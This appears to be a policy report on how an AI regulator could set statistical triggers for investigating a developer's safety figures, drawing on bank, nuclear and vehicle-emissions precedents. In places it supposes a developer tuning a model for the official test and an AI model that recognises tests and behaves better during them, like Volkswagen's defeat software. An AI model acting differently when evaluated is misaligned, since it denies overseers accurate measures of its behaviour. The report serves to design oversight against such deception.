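A regulator that tracks very many measures may prefer to limit the share of its alarms that are false. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a system that could monitor about 200,000 series of hospital deaths at once. They found that keeping false alarms below 10 percent of all alarms usually meant a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each series, and the regulator adopted that rate as a fixed rule. A fixed rule is easier to explain than one that changes with the data.

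An AI regulator would make far fewer comparisons. With ten developers each reporting 20 measures four times a year, it would make 800 a year. If all ten were honest, it could expect 40 false alarms a year at the 5 percent level, two at 0.25 percent and fewer than one at 0.1 percent.

### Checking repeatedly over time

Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. A regulator that runs a new test each month at the 5 percent level has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it keeps adding requests to one test and checks the result ten times, the chance is about 19 percent. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that an auditor who never stops looking is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing is wrong. Ordinary methods are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance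 (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026).

Anytime-valid tests solve this by allowing the auditor to look after every request. In the example, the auditor would test the claim of 2 percent against the alternative of 4.5 percent:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Send a new request, chosen at random from the test set.
3. If the model complies, multiply the score by 4.5 / 2 = 2.25. If it refuses, multiply by 95.5 / 98 = 0.9745.
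4. If the score reaches 20, the trigger fires. Otherwise, send another request or stop.

The limit of 20 is 1 divided by the accepted false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If the true rate is 2 percent, the score stays the same on average, because 0.02 × 2.25 + 0.98 × 0.9745 = 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1, plays a fair game and can't borrow. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long the game lasts.

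Seven compliances in the first 100 requests would bring the score to about 26 and fire the trigger, while six would leave the score at about 11. If the true rate is 4.5 percent, the trigger fires after roughly 250 to 300 requests on average. The number is this low partly because the rule treats the developer's 2 percent as exact, though it is also an estimate. A more cautious regulator would test against 3 percent, the claim plus a 1-point tolerance, and would need 900 to 1,000 requests on average.

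The rule is less suitable for watching a developer for years. After 1,000 requests at an honest rate of 2 percent, the score would typically have fallen to about 0.0001. If the developer then weakened its safeguards, the score would take about four times as long to reach the trigger as it would starting from 1.

A cumulative sum avoids this because it can't fall below zero. The version that Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe works as follows:

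new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + 2 × (statistic - 1))

They give 3 as a usual threshold for an alert and 5 for an alarm. Starting from zero, a single statistic of 3.16 brings the sum to 4.32, which is an alert but not an alarm. If a developer instead has a statistic of 1.90 every quarter, with both sides running new tests each time, the sum rises to 1.8, then 3.6, then 5.4. It passes the alarm threshold in the third quarter although no single result reaches 1.96. A cumulative sum is therefore useful against a developer that misstates its figures by slightly too little to set off a single-test trigger. Unlike the anytime-valid test, a cumulative sum will produce a false alarm if it runs long enough, so the regulator has to decide how often it can accept one.

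Following several measures over time requires correcting for both the number of measures and the repeated checks. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) explains that the standard method multiplies the limit for an anytime-valid test by the number of measures. With 20 measures, the test statistic for one of them would have to reach 400 instead of 20.

They also study combined scores. If the measures are independent, the regulator can multiply their scores and keep the limit at 20. Twenty measures that each reached only 1.2 would give a product of 38 and fire the trigger, although no single measure looked suspicious. But that alarm would show only that something was wrong somewhere, so a regulator that must confine its assessment to a particular suspicion would have trouble using it.

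### Comparing developers with each other

A rule that flags any developer more than three standard deviations from the mean may be useless for the largest models, because so few developers make them. (The standard deviation measures how widely the values are spread.) Shiffler showed that in a group of *n*, no value can lie more than (*n* - 1)/√*n* sample standard deviations from the mean. For ten developers the maximum is 2.85, so the rule can never flag a developer in a group of ten or fewer.

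Suppose nine models comply with 2 percent of harmful requests and a tenth complies with 90 percent. The tenth model's rate raises the mean and greatly increases the standard deviation, so it lies only 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) warn of such failures in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a guide for quality inspectors. They also show the opposite problem in large groups. Among 40 ordinary values, the highest is at least three standard deviations above the true mean 5.3 percent of the time by chance.

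Medians work better in small groups because one extreme value barely moves them. A common rule is

score = 0.6745 × (value - median) / median distance from the median

with a flag for scores above 3.5 in either direction. Suppose nine developers have rates of 1.2, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 4.5 percent. The median is 2.0 and the median distance from it is 0.4, so the last developer scores 4.2 and gets a flag. By the ordinary method it is only 2.4 standard deviations from the mean. The median rule has its own weakness, since it can flag a trivial difference when most developers have nearly identical rates.

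To look for false reports, the regulator should compare the developers' discrepancies, meaning the rate it measures for each developer's model minus the rate that developer reported. An unusual rate by itself suggests an unusual model, not a false report. If the regulator's rates are about 2.5 points higher than those reported by all nine developers, its harness or grader may be the cause. If eight discrepancies are close to zero and the ninth is 2.5 points, the harness or grader is a much less likely cause.

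### Past values and fixed limits

A regulator can also compare a developer with its own past results, which works even if there is only one developer. A single past result may be unusually good by chance, so the regulator should average several earlier tests to set the baseline. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give the example of a hospital trust in Somerset that had 37 cases of a drug-resistant infection in 2002–03 and 23 the following year. Its targets were based on the year with 23 cases. Over the next three years it had 40, 41 and 38 cases, and missed its target each time.

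A fixed limit, such as a maximum compliance rate of 3 percent, requires no comparison with peers or past results. It tests whether the model is safe enough, so a developer could fail it despite reporting honestly. A tiny difference can also decide the result. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge lost one of its three stars because it was four short of the required number of junior doctors, out of 417, signed up to new working hours.

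With a fixed limit, the regulator also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. It can presume that the model is within the limit unless tests show otherwise, or, as Feng and colleagues do, presume that it is over the limit until tests show that it is safe. A small sample helps the developer under the first approach but hurts it under the second. The developer's 20 compliances in 1,000 requests would show a rate below 3 percent in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, but two in 100 would not.

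### What statistics cannot settle

No formula gives the right tolerance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues say that the health regulator set its tolerances for infection targets only after lengthy discussion, and allowed less where it thought hospitals could do more to improve. An AI regulator might similarly allow a tolerance of 1 point on a test for rude jokes and almost none on a test for help with nerve agents.

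The acceptable rate of false alarms is also a policy choice, and it can be higher for a letter than for an assessment. Iglewicz and Hoaglin similarly recommend strict rules for discarding a value but much looser ones for deciding to look into it.

A statistically significant difference may also be unimportant. With 100,000 requests on each side, a gap between 2.0 and 2.2 percent gives a statistic of 3.1, nearly the same as in the original example. The gap is real but may make no difference to anyone's safety. A gap too small to be significant could include one answer with working instructions for a weapon, so the regulator should read the answers as well as count them.

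### Automatic or discretionary?

An automatic trigger obliges the regulator to open an assessment whenever the statistic passes the bar. Developers can predict it, and officials can't spare a powerful company or single out an unpopular one. But the regulator would have to assess a developer even after finding an obvious innocent cause, such as a faulty grader. A developer that knows the bar can also calculate how much it can safely hide. With a 1-point tolerance, a bar of 1.96 and 1,000 requests on each side, it could expect a gap of about 2.5 points to avoid triggering an assessment roughly half the time.

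Under a discretionary trigger, the same result requires the regulator to decide whether to open an assessment and to explain its decision. England's health regulator had a system closer to this, according to Spiegelhalter and colleagues. Between August 2007 and July 2008, it handled 85 alerts about high death rates. Staff first checked whether errors in the records or the mix of patients could explain the alerts, and raised only 42 with the hospitals. They began by asking the hospitals for information, and often needed to do nothing more.

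Discretion can also delay action. Alerts about the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust began in mid-2007, and the trust repeatedly blamed them on how it coded its records. The regulator opened an investigation in March 2008 and found sustained excess deaths, particularly among emergency patients. A duty to give reasons might have helped if it had required officials to state the evidence for the trust's explanation.

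The best arrangement for AI is probably to make the easy steps automatic and the intrusive one, opening an assessment, discretionary. When the trigger fires, the regulator would have to ask the developer for an explanation and repeat the test with new requests. If the gap remained, the regulator would have to open an assessment or publish its reasons for not doing so, leaving out trade secrets. It should judge the repeat test on the new results alone. It chose the developer because the first result was extreme, so including that result would bias the judgment. ASTM, which publishes technical standards, advises caution when an odd value is itself the main evidence that something went wrong.

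A regulator would need to publish at least the following before collecting any results. The values are illustrations.

| What to specify | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Measure and direction | Compliance with harmful requests; only a higher rate in the regulator's test counts |
| Sample | At least 3,700 separate questions on each side, for 80 percent power against a gap of 2.5 points |
| Grading | The same grader for both sides, with people checking a sample of its decisions |
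| Tolerance | 1 percentage point |
| First bar | 2.81, a one-sided 5 percent level shared among 20 measures |
| Repeated checks | A cumulative sum each quarter, with an alert at 3 and an alarm at 5 |
| Automatic response | A request for information within a week and a new test within a month |
| Bar for the new test | 1.645, because the regulator is now testing only one measure |
| Decision | Within 30 days of the new test, with written reasons |

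The regulator should test the whole procedure before relying on it to accuse anyone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model, so there is no real difference to find. If the regulator and several developers ran null tests and the trigger fired more often than the published rate, the regulator would know that its standard errors were too small or its tests were not comparable.

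## How have other regulators set and justified such triggers?

Regulators of banks and nuclear power stations publish numerical thresholds in advance and supervise a company more closely when it crosses one. These thresholds mostly detect poor performance. Two cases of false reporting, North Korea's plutonium declaration of 1992 and Volkswagen's diesel cars, were discovered without a preset threshold, when outsiders took physical measurements that did not match the official figures.

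### Bank capital: counting the days a forecast fails

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital to cover possible losses. Since the late 1990s, supervisors have let banks calculate much of this capital with their own risk models, so a bank can save money by understating its risk. To check this, central banks and supervisors agreed on a standard, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996).

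Each day, the bank's model gives a value-at-risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. Every quarter, the supervisor counts the exceptions, meaning the days on which the bank lost more than that, over the latest 250 trading days. An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average. If one day's result does not affect another's, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

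P(*k*) = (number of ways to choose *k* days from 250) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 - *k*)

For example, an accurate model has no exceptions 8.1 percent of the time and exactly five 6.7 percent of the time. The committee repeated the calculation for models whose estimates cover only 98, 97, 96 or 95 percent of days. The table shows how often each kind of error occurs if a supervisor rejects models that reach a given number of exceptions.

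| Reject at | False alarm: accurate model rejected | Miss: 98 percent model accepted | Miss: 97 percent | Miss: 96 percent | Miss: 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 exceptions | 24.2% | 26.2% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 4.1% | 61.6% | 23.7% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 86.9% | 52.4% | 21.5% | 6.5% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 93.4% | 66.3% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
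| 10 | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 45.5% | 19.5% |

If trading results follow a normal distribution, a model that covers 97 percent of days instead of 99 percent gives risk estimates that are about a fifth too low. No row of the table keeps both kinds of error small, so the committee rejected a single threshold and created three zones: green for up to four exceptions, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more.

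The yellow zone begins at five exceptions, the smallest number for which an accurate model would have that many or fewer at least 95 percent of the time. The false-alarm rate is 10.8 percent, rather than 5 percent or less, because the 95 percent includes accurate models with exactly five exceptions, which are already in the yellow zone. The start of the red zone is set the same way, using 99.99 percent.

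A bank's zone affected its capital requirement, which in 1996 was based on three times its value-at-risk. Five exceptions raised the multiplier to 3.4, nine to 3.85 and ten to 4. The committee justified the first increase as the amount needed to correct the bank's estimate. Five exceptions in 250 days implies 98 percent coverage instead of the intended 99 percent. Under a normal distribution, the 99 percent loss is about 1.14 times the 98 percent loss, so the multiplier of 3 has to rise by 14 percent, or about 0.4.

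In the yellow zone, the supervisor presumes that the increase applies unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank has to document and explain every exception, and the supervisor treats an exception caused by a faulty data feed more seriously than one caused by bad luck. In the red zone the increase is automatic, with an exemption only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden change in how markets behave. The formula above treats ten exceptions in one crisis as ten separate failures, even though they may all have the same cause. This happened in 2020, when the pandemic caused exceptions at many banks at once. EU legislators then allowed supervisors to disregard exceptions that did not result from faults in the model.

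In *Panel Discussion*, a set of comments from 1996, an early critic criticized the statistics as too crude. The critic objected that the committee had applied standard decision theory to an unsuitable model and left problem cases to ad hoc judgement, and asked whether supervisors had enough staff to exercise so much discretion. The approach's main advantage was that it gave supervisors a simple one-page table. The committee admitted that the test could not reliably separate good models from bad ones, but preferred an imperfect published standard to pure judgement.

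The zones have lasted. The current version of the rule, in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, has the same boundaries and calls the yellow zone amber. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2, which leaves the maximum penalty at one third. The committee has also added three features that make the test harder to pass by luck or omission:

- If a bank can't produce a day's result or risk estimate, that day counts as an exception.
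- Each trading desk has its own limit. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 percent level, or more than 30 at the 97.5 percent level, must use a standard formula instead of its own model.
- The bank must compare the daily profits that its risk model calculates with those from the desk's own pricing systems. If the correlation falls below 0.7, the desk also has to use the standard formula.

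An AI regulator could adopt the idea of testing a company against its own forecast. A developer might state that, in 99 out of 100 spot checks, its released model will comply with no more than 3 percent of harmful requests. The regulator would then count the checks that exceeded 3 percent. The rule on missing data would be just as useful, because a company would gain nothing by losing an awkward result.

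The difficulty is getting enough checks. With one check a month, a regulator that queried any exception in a year would have a false-alarm rate of 11 percent, about the same as at the edge of the yellow zone. But it would miss 69 percent of cases in which forecasts held only 97 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a bank supervisor with 250 days of results. Automated tests of refusals could run daily, with new requests each time. Long tests of hacking skill would cost too much to repeat so often, and developers would replace many models before a year's results came in.

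Bank supervisors also have a convenient response, which is to raise a bank's capital requirement somewhat. This corrects for the suspected error without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and a bank that exaggerates its risk to avoid exceptions has to hold extra capital. An AI regulator has no comparable requirement to adjust. The nearest equivalent might be more frequent testing for a developer in the yellow zone.

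### Nuclear power: past performance and accident risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000 because its previous system of grading plants had a reputation for being inconsistent and subjective. Each quarter, plant owners submit nearly two dozen performance indicators, according to *Reactor Performance* (2024), a record of ratings published by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear. The NRC rates each indicator and each inspection finding green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern.

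One indicator counts scrams, which are sudden shutdowns of the reactor. The formula adjusts for how long the reactor ran:

value = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 / hours of operation

A reactor with four scrams in 8,000 hours scores 3.5. A score above 3 is white, above 6 yellow and above 25 red, so this reactor is white.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives different justifications for the three limits. To set the limit of 3, staff took each plant's worst recorded value and chose a round number that about 95 percent of plants had stayed below. They rejected the mean plus two standard deviations because a few very poor plants would have raised the limit. A white result therefore means that a plant is outside the industry's normal range, though the NRC still considers its performance acceptable.

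The limits of 6 and 25 come from estimated accident risk. Engineers used computer models of accidents to estimate how the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core would rise with more frequent scrams. They set the yellow limit where that chance would rise by 1 in 100,000 a year, and the red limit where it would rise by 1 in 10,000. The NRC already used the first figure to judge permanent changes to a plant, and the reasoning was that poor performance nobody corrects is also a permanent change. Even a red result is meant to leave a margin before the public is in undue danger.

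For many indicators, the NRC could not link the limits to risk. Unplanned changes in power are a useful early warning, but nobody could calculate how much risk they add, so that indicator has no yellow or red level. Other limits come from existing legal requirements or professional judgement.

The limit for emergency drills shows how rough that judgement can be. Staff estimated from inspection reports that plants had succeeded in 96 percent of 1,410 drill tasks, such as classifying an accident and notifying the authorities. They used a standard deviation of 9.7 points and rounded the result to a limit of 90 percent. The NRC concedes that its method "may not be a mathematically rigorous use" of the term "standard deviation". A plant has about 120 tasks in two years, and the usual formula gives a standard deviation of 1.7 points for that number. A typical plant would therefore almost never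 fall below the limit by chance, but a plant that had become noticeably worse could still stay above it. Experts from the NRC, the states and the industry accepted 90 percent as a high but achievable standard, and it has remained in use.

The NRC also considered how plants would react to being measured. Industry representatives feared that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor by hand because the shutdown would count against them. The NRC tried a replacement indicator for six months but kept the original because the replacement would probably miss some scrams (rapid shutdowns). For emergency drills, NRC staff realised that a plant could rehearse one team repeatedly and report only that team's results, so they added a second indicator that requires at least 80 percent of key emergency staff to take part in drills that count. An AI developer could likewise tune one version of its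 model for the official test, and a similar rule would require it to test the version most customers use.

An Action Matrix then converts colours into responses. A plant in Column 1 gets only the baseline inspections that every plant receives. In Columns 2 and 3, the NRC's regional office carries out supplemental inspections to examine the cause of the problem and check whether the owner has corrected it. Headquarters becomes involved in Columns 4 and 5, and a plant in Column 5 may not operate. The colour determines the minimum response, so the regional office must act on a white result even if it trusts the owner.

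#### Did the indicators work?

Before adopting the indicators, the NRC tested them on 17 reactors that its senior managers had already rated. The indicators generally distinguished the best reactors from the worst but were less effective for those in between. Some plants had poor ratings because of design problems that no indicator measured, and the NRC expected its inspectors to find those. A separate check of the indicator for radioactive releases covered 17 sites. None of the six good performers crossed the white limit, but only four of the 11 poor ones did.

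Early on, the indicators failed to detect a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's indicators had been green because the leak was too small to exceed the leakage limit and no indicator measured corrosion of the lid.

Long-term results look better. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that events that could have led to core damage have fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years. Scrams since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of results worse than green has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014.

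These figures don't show that the triggers caused the improvement, because no comparable group of reactors went without them. The NRC attributes much of the drop in worse-than-green results to modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous, and some of it to revised security thresholds. Owners may also have learned to manage the indicators. The decline in precursors to core damage is better evidence that safety improved, because the criteria for counting them have changed little.

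In 2026 the NRC loosened the system. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) of 26 January, several white results no longer add up to a move from Column 2 to Column 3. White findings that the owner identified itself no longer count in the matrix, though inspectors still follow them up. In another of the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated 25 March, the commissioners approved shorter baseline inspections. Together with earlier changes, the staff's proposals would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent. The reasons were partly political, since a presidential order and a 2024 law had told the NRC to reduce burdens on the industry. The commissioners ordered a later review of the combined effects and allowed staff to restore inspections if safety declines significantly.

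The changed treatment of problems that owners find themselves would suit AI well, because it would not penalise developers for looking hard for incidents. No longer adding up white results is a worse model, because several modest problems in different areas can point to bad management even if none is serious alone. The cut in baseline inspections also depends on indicators that can stay green while a plant deteriorates, as happened at Davis-Besse.

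An AI regulator could follow the NRC in separating "unusual" from "dangerous", but at present it could set only the lower limit, for "unusual". Nobody has a model that converts a rise in harmful answers from 2 to 4 percent into a yearly probability of catastrophe. The NRC left its higher levels blank when it lacked such a model, and an AI regulator should do the same and rely on examination instead of inventing a limit for "dangerous". Even the lower limit would be weak because there are so few developers. Five percent of about 100 reactors is five reactors, but 5 percent of ten developers is less than one.

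### Nuclear safeguards: missing material and mismatched samples

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with safeguards agreements do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium in bulk, inspectors draw up an account much like a shop's stock check:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts - shipments - closing stock

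The discrepancy is rarely zero, because scales and chemical analyses are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors therefore test it by dividing it by its standard error.

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and ends with 560. The account is 40 kilograms short. For such plants, the IAEA assumes a measurement error with a standard deviation of about 1 percent, here 80 kilograms, so the shortfall is only half a standard deviation. A one-sided test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would trigger an alarm at 132 kilograms. For a 95 percent chance of detection, about 263 kilograms would have to be missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so enough plutonium for over 30 bombs could disappear before inspectors could reliably detect the loss from the account alone.

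More frequent accounting helps detect sudden thefts, but a thief could still remove a little at a time, so the IAEA also uses seals, cameras and on-site inspectors. The compute accounting that Baker and colleagues propose for data centres works the same way and has the same weakness. If inspectors can estimate a data centre's yearly total of 10^27 operations to within 10 percent, the uncertainty is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold for a model with systemic risk.

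#### The North Korean declaration

The North Korean case began with a different kind of comparison, between the country's declaration and inspectors' samples. In its first declaration of nuclear material, submitted on 4 May 1992, North Korea said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors arrived in June and took samples of the plutonium and of the radioactive waste left by the separation.

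Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council that the samples contradicted the declaration in three ways (IAEA, 1993). The composition of the waste implied plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the composition of the plutonium implied waste that it had not shown to inspectors. Blix compared the declared plutonium and waste to two gloves that do not match. The analyses also suggested several rounds of separation instead of one. Laboratories can estimate when plutonium was separated because one form of it decays into americium at a known rate, so older plutonium contains more americium.

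The evidence could not show whether grams or kilograms were missing, and no numerical threshold required the IAEA to act. Blix said that errors in such declarations are common and that inspectors usually clear them up, as they did with some minor ones in this case. The major ones remained suspicious because they were still unexplained after months of questions.

The IAEA also received satellite pictures from a third party. One site looked like a waste store that someone had covered with earth and planted with trees. At another, officials had visited what they were told was a one-storey building, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor that suggested waste disposal. Waste was a good thing to look for because a few kilograms of plutonium are about the size of a fist, while producing each kilogram leaves some 200 cubic metres of waste.

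The agency escalated in small steps:

1. From summer 1992, inspectors and North Korean experts discussed the inconsistencies.
2. At a meeting that began on 30 November, Blix asked for an informal visit to the two sites, hoping that it would be easier to accept than a formal inspection. North Korea did not refuse but never agreed.
3. In January 1993, the IAEA referred to its right to special inspections, which go beyond the places a country has declared. A mission to Pyongyang and two more weeks of talks achieved nothing.
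4. On 9 February, the IAEA formally requested a special inspection of both sites. It had never before done this for an undeclared site.
5. North Korea replied that the sites were military. On 25 February, the IAEA's board called for access and gave the country a month.
6. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
7. On 1 April, the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

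North Korea's breach was its failure to cooperate, particularly its refusal to let IAEA inspectors resolve the discrepancy. The IAEA never had to prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium. This is a strong reason to punish obstruction separately from the suspected wrongdoing, as the EU's AI Act does.

The refusal also showed that a right of entry achieves little without someone able to enforce it. According to the IAEA (1994), the inconsistencies were unchanged and it still had no access a year later. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that North Korea was destroying other evidence in May 1994 by unloading fuel rods that could have revealed the reactor's history, and that Blix warned the chance to set some aside for measurement would disappear "within days".

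An AI developer is far easier to compel than a state with an army if it has staff, customers or assets in the regulator's territory. If it has none, its position is closer to North Korea's, and it could respond to a demand by leaving the market. In either case, evidence could be lost, because a developer can delete logs faster than a state can unload a reactor. A regulator should order the developer to preserve its logs before starting a long argument about access.

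The advice to look for waste also applies to AI models. Someone can copy a finished model onto a few disks, but training it leaves cloud and electricity bills. A regulator that suspects an undeclared model is more likely to find those bills than the model itself.

### Vehicle emissions: the laboratory and the road

Carmakers have to prove that a new model meets pollution limits before they can sell it. For decades they did this in laboratories, by running a car on rollers through a set pattern of speeds. The set pattern makes cars easy to compare but also makes the test easy to recognise.

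In May 2014, engineers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars they had driven on American roads with portable instruments. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road as well, so the Volkswagen results were unlikely to be due to faulty instruments or to driving too hard for any car to meet the limit.

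A discrepancy this large would have exceeded any sensible tolerance, yet regulators needed almost 16 months to establish its cause. The US Environmental Protection Agency described the delay in its September 2015 notice of violation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. California's Air Resources Board then tested the updated cars and found little improvement. It also checked Volkswagen's other explanations, but none accounted for the results.

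The regulators finally told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions. In early September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected when a car was being tested, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during tests. It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

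The regulators succeeded because they tested each innocent explanation and could withhold approval for the company's new cars. The company had to show that those cars complied, so the regulators could refuse approval without first proving deception. A regulator investigating an AI model already on sale usually has less leverage, although the European Commission can restrict such a model or withdraw it from the market.

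Repeating the laboratory test would have confirmed Volkswagen's false figures, because the cars recognised it. If an AI model also recognises tests, a regulator would have to measure it in conditions that look like ordinary use, perhaps through a customer account that the developer can't identify or by checking a sample of real conversations with privacy safeguards.

Comparing manufacturers would not have been enough either. The European Commission's researchers had reported in 2011 that diesel cars from several manufacturers emitted well above the limit on the road, so excess emissions alone did not show which manufacturer was cheating.

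#### A permitted ratio

European legislators and officials had already begun to prepare a road test, and they finished the rules after the scandal. The rules multiply the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor":

maximum on the road = conformity factor × laboratory limit

The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides from a diesel car is 80 milligrams per kilometre. The factor has fallen in stages:

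| Applies to new types from | Conformity factor | Maximum on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 (originally 1.5) | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

A car type that exceeds the maximum can't get approval for sale. The factor of 2.1 combined two allowances, one of which was for measurement error, since portable instruments are less precise than those in a laboratory. The Commission had to review this allowance every year, and reduced it from 50 percent to 43 percent and then to 10 percent as the instruments improved. The other allowance was temporary and gave carmakers time to redesign their cars.

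Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the second allowance in court. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had in effect weakened a limit that only legislators could change. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. An AI regulator should separate the two allowances from the start. It can defend a tolerance for measurement error with trial data, and should leave any extra leniency to whoever has the authority to grant it.

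A similar ratio could limit how much worse an AI model may behave in use than in its official test. If a model complied with 2 percent of harmful requests in the test and the permitted ratio was 1.5, the regulator would accept up to 3 percent in use. The comparison would be fair only with a similar mix of requests, because real users' requests might be easier or harder than those in the test. Road tests must include roughly equal shares of urban, rural and motorway driving to address this problem. An AI regulator could sort real requests into categories and give each category the same weight as in the official test.

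### What these regulators had that an AI regulator lacks

Four conditions recur in these cases, although none of the regulators enjoyed all of them in full.

| Condition | Banks | Reactors | North Korea | Cars | Large AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long data series | About 250 results a year | Indicators every quarter since 2000 | A few months of samples | Long for laboratories, short for roads | Short, and broken by new models and tests |
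| Many comparable firms | Yes, but each is tested against its own forecast | About 100 reactors | No | Yes | A handful of developers |
| Physical quantity | No, but profits and losses are recorded daily | Mostly counts of physical events | Yes | Yes | Only computing work and its traces |
| Right of entry | Yes | Yes, with resident inspectors | Yes, but unenforceable | Regulators can test any car and refuse approval | Strong for models in the EU; weaker in US states |

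The small number of AI developers is the easiest of these gaps to work around. Bank supervisors and the IAEA compare a company's or country's statement with what actually happened, and a trigger for AI can do the same with a developer's statement, even when there is only one developer.

The short data series is harder to remedy. The NRC based its first limits on years of records and tested them on plants whose quality it already knew. Regulators have no list of AI developers known to have reported honestly or dishonestly, so they can measure a trigger's false-alarm rate in trials but can only guess how often it would miss wrongdoing. They could begin collecting comparable results now and publish provisional limits, as the NRC did when it lowered its limit for power changes from eight to six after reviewing new data.

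The lack of a physical quantity to measure matters most. North Korea and Volkswagen could dispute what a measurement meant, but the plutonium and exhaust gas did not depend on how a question was worded. Because a model's score does depend on wording, an AI developer can nearly always blame the prompt or the harness for a discrepancy, and sometimes it will be right. For measures other than training computation, a regulator needs the developer's own logs to settle the argument, so it must rely on the right to examine them for much of what other regulators could establish from physical evidence.

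## What would the assessment examine, and how would it end?

An assessment should begin with the disputed figure and widen only as far as necessary. In the example used to calculate the trigger, a developer reported that its model complied with 2 percent of harmful requests, but the regulator measured 4.5 percent. Suppose a new test confirms the gap, the developer fails to explain it satisfactorily, and the regulator sends in examiners.

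### From the disputed figure outwards

The examiners first repeat the measurement under settings that both sides have agreed in writing. They need the developer's original requests and test harness, and access to the model with generous usage limits and the option of turning safety filters on and off. With two sets of requests and two harnesses, they can run four combinations. Invented results might look like this:

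| | Developer's harness | Regulator's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's requests | 2.1 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Regulator's requests | 2.3 percent | 4.5 percent |

The choice of requests hardly affects the result here, and the harness accounts for nearly the whole gap. The examiners would compare the two harnesses and might find that the developer's adds a hidden instruction telling the model to be cautious. If customers' versions have the same instruction, the regulator's figure is misleading. If they don't, the developer's figure is accurate, but for a version of the product that nobody uses. If all four combinations had instead given about 4.5 percent, the examiners would have to ask whether the developer had tested a different model.

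The assessment may involve three versions of the model: the one tested to get the published figure, the one the developer has supplied for the assessment, and the one customers now use. Brundage and colleagues propose comparing the last two by building a statistical signature of each. For example, examiners could send the same prompts to the supplied model and, through an ordinary customer account, to the public one. They would then check whether the answers differ more than two sets of answers from a single model would.

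A more reliable check is to compute a digital fingerprint of the file that holds the model's weights, because changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The examiners need access to the computers that serve customers to do this. They also need the hidden instructions and filters used there, which can make two products with identical weights behave differently.

Examiners can learn from the developer's test logs how it arrived at its figure, provided that they get the record of every run and not just the published one. Suppose the true rate is 4.5 percent, and the developer ran the test ten times and published the lowest result. With 1,000 requests per run, the lowest result would typically be about 3.5 percent, so this selection could not explain a figure of 2 percent. With only 100 requests per run, the lowest result would be 2 percent or less about 84 percent of the time. The published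 result would come from a real run, and nobody could detect the selection without the records of the other nine.

The examiners should also read release checklists, internal risk assessments and messages about the test, which may show who knew of a higher score and when. Interviews are more useful after this reading, because the examiners can then ask about particular runs and decisions. They should separately interview the people who ran the test and the managers who approved the report.

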